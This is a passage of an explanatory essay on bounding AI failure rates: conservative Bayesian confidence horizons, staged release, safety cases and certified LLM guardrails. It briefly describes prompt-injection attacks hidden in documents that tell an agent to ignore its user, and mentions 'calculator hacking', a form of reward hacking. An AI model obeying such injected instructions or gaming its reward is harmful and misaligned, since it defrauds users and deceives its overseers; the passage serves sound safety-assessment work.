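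In the simplest version, the assessor supplies only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and the method uses the worst case for everything else. The table shows how much more the system can operate with 95% confidence of no accident, as a multiple of its accident-free operation so far.

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 times past operation |
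| 82% | 1 time |
| 50% | 0.2 times |
| 7% | 0.04 times |

If a mine has a fixed number of self-driving trucks and prior confidence is 92%, one year without an accident justifies operating them for the next five. Five years without an accident is enough to justify operating them for the rest of a 30-year working life.

The horizon covers less calendar time if the fleet grows. When a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time elapsed, so a horizon of 5 times past operation lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the period so far. Software can spread much faster than trucks. If an AI service completes 1,000 tasks a day for 100 days, a fivefold horizon covers 500,000 further tasks. If use then rises to 100,000 tasks a day, the service completes them in five days. A developer should therefore limit each stage by amount of use, not by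 number of weeks.

Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for the general public is free of dangerous faults. For early trials, they substitute 80% confidence that it causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometers. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of an accident, each month of accident-free driving by one car then justifies three more car-months. The substitution works for about the first 100 car-months, because even a car that averaged one accident per 100 million kilometers would have only a 1% chance of an accident in that time.

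The payment agent has the same limitation. With 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a million, 100,000 successful tests give a 95% horizon of about 38,000 real payments. More successful tests cannot extend the horizon beyond about 51,000, because an agent that fails once in a million payments has a 5% chance of failing within that many. A longer horizon requires a stronger prior or a higher accepted risk.

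The best argument for staged release is that it replaces simulated use with real use while limiting the damage. A small release would have revealed the calculator hacking that OpenAI's simulation underestimated 21-fold. The prior confidence can also be well below the confidence the developer wants at each stage. If a stage is as long as all past operation, a prior confidence of 82% is enough to reach 95% for that stage.

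This advantage disappears when the assessor extrapolates far beyond past operation. To be 95% confident that the system will run without an accident for a hundred times as long as it already has, the assessor needs about 95% prior confidence, so the operating record adds almost nothing. The method also assumes that someone notices every accident promptly and that later users resemble earlier ones. If an accident would be irreversible, a 5% risk per stage is far too high, and reducing it to 1% for a stage as long as all past operation requires 96% prior confidence.

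### Arguing from design

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including AI, have since adopted them. Besides test results, the argument can cover how engineers built the system, what they proved about it and which safeguards surround it.

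A safety case can make a lower reliability sufficient. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was originally supposed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Bishop and colleagues report that regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Testing after the reactor was licensed supported the figure with high confidence. About 4,600 failure-free demands are enough to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, so it was practical to test this claim, unlike many in aviation.

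The payment company could try something similar. If a separate check stops at least two-thirds of wrong payments, the bound of 3 in 100,000 falls to the tolerable 1 in 100,000. But the agent made no errors in the tests, so the company has none on which to measure the check. It could plant false payments, but these may be easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes. Bishop and colleagues make the same objection to safety monitors in cars, whose effectiveness depends on the particular car.

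Other design evidence, such as the number of bugs engineers have fixed, is also hard to turn into a failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years on average, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

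Formal proof can replace sampling, but proofs about language models cover very little so far. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a detector of harmful requests that uses GPT-4o and random changes to its input. On average, the guarantee covers changes to about two tokens, but an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

Design arguments have also been badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of failed assessments. Despite expensive verification, early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

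Regulators differ in how much statistical evidence they ask for. American and European aviation regulators accept evidence of good engineering practice for design faults, including software faults, and don't require statistical evidence that the one-in-a-billion target is met. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, which include statistical testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, sets target failure probabilities but doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that a system meets them.

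Safety cases for advanced AI have not yet produced usable confidence figures either, judging by a detailed example from August 2026. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case called RobotCorp and concludes that the case is too immature for figures on confidence or remaining doubt. The case includes an argument from Google DeepMind that a model lacks the abilities it would need to cause certain harms. An analysis of how much the test results should raise belief in that argument found only weak support for its stronger claims, such as that the model lacks the stealth of the most capable humans. Withholding a figure seems more honest than giving a precise one that nobody can defend, but it means the decision to release such a system rests on judgment.

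### Certifying a guardrail

A developer who can't bound the failure rate of a whole system may still be able to bound that of one part. A guardrail is a filter that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs, and its miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through. Miss rates of 10% or 20% are high enough to measure with a few hundred examples.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) builds guardrails from ordinary language models. The developer writes an instruction telling the model what to block, and the method searches for the instruction that lets through the most harmless inputs while keeping the miss rate below a certified limit.

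The first method is to write 20 instructions and then test them all on the same set of attacks. Since any of the 20 could look good by luck, the method divides the 10% error probability among them and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each. This makes the test much stricter. With the 149 attacks in the smaller collection of malicious prompts, an instruction tested alone could miss nine and still be certified to miss at most 10% of attacks, but each of the 20 may miss only five.

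The second method rewrites instructions in response to earlier results. Checking each new version against the same attacks would normally invalidate the bound, because the instructions would adapt to those attacks. To prevent this, the method releases only limited information from each check and stops when it has used up its error allowance. It certified an instruction in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit, while the first method certified none in four of them.

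The table shows the second method's results with GPT-5.4 mini on attacks hidden in documents, such as a web page containing instructions for an AI agent to ignore its user.

| Certified limit on missed attacks | Missed in a separate test | Harmless documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| None (original instruction) | 38% | 93% |

In 50 repetitions with GPT-4o mini and a 20% limit on the miss rate, the method certified an instruction 49 times. The miss rate on separate test data was below the limit every time.

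These certificates are useful even if the guardrail misses up to 10% of hidden instructions. If at most 1 in 10,000 invoices contains such instructions, attacks cause at most one wrong payment per 100,000 invoices, even if the payment agent obeys every instruction that gets through. The rate of wrong payments is too hard to test directly, so the developer tests two easier claims, one about how often attacks occur and one about how often the guardrail misses them.

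But attackers decide how often to attack, and the agent would also make ordinary mistakes. Similarly, a spending limit caps the loss from each wrong payment but not the number of wrong payments.

### A certificate holds for one pattern of use

Every bound so far assumes that the tests resemble future use, but a system's reliability can depend on what each user asks. Zhao reports that GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for each one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%, so a general failure rate for the model would be wrong for both.

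Zhao therefore argues that a reliability claim should name the users, the task, what counts as a failure and the exact version of the service. The version includes the model's instructions, filters and sources of information, because a change to any of them can alter the model's behavior. In one study that Zhao cites, even changing a question's format without changing its meaning moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

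Williams and colleagues' forecasts for OpenAI's models missed by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024. They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI updated the instructions during that time. A bound computed in the first week may therefore not hold for the same model a few months later.

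Attackers violate the sampling assumption more thoroughly. Suppose the payment agent fails on only one unusual invoice layout, which ordinary suppliers use once in a million invoices. An attacker who discovers the layout can use it on every invoice, and the agent will fail on all of them. Running more tests on ordinary invoices would not help, because the bound on the failure rate for those invoices was already correct.

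The guardrail certificates have the same gap, as Jawad and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the attacker up to 100 variations of each attack. Guardrails from two ordinary optimization methods let through at least one variation of 80% of the attacks, compared with no more than 7% for the guardrail with a certified limit of 10%. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only 30 attacks. Two successful attacks out of 30 give a 95% upper bound of about 20%, and that bound applies only to attackers who use the same kinds of variation.

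Updates are a more routine problem, because restarting the count of tests from zero for every new version of the payment agent seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to updates by having the assessor add one more number, the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The table shows the results of their formula for the payment agent after the old version's 100,000 successful tests.

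| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free tests for 95% confidence in 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 11,000 |
| 95% | 85,000 |
| 80% | 218,000 |

A developer releasing a new version every month could perhaps run 11,000 tests each time, but is unlikely to manage 218,000. At 80%, the old record helps less than a fresh argument for the new version, because if engineers were again 90% confident in a rate of 1 in a million, they would need only 83,000 tests.
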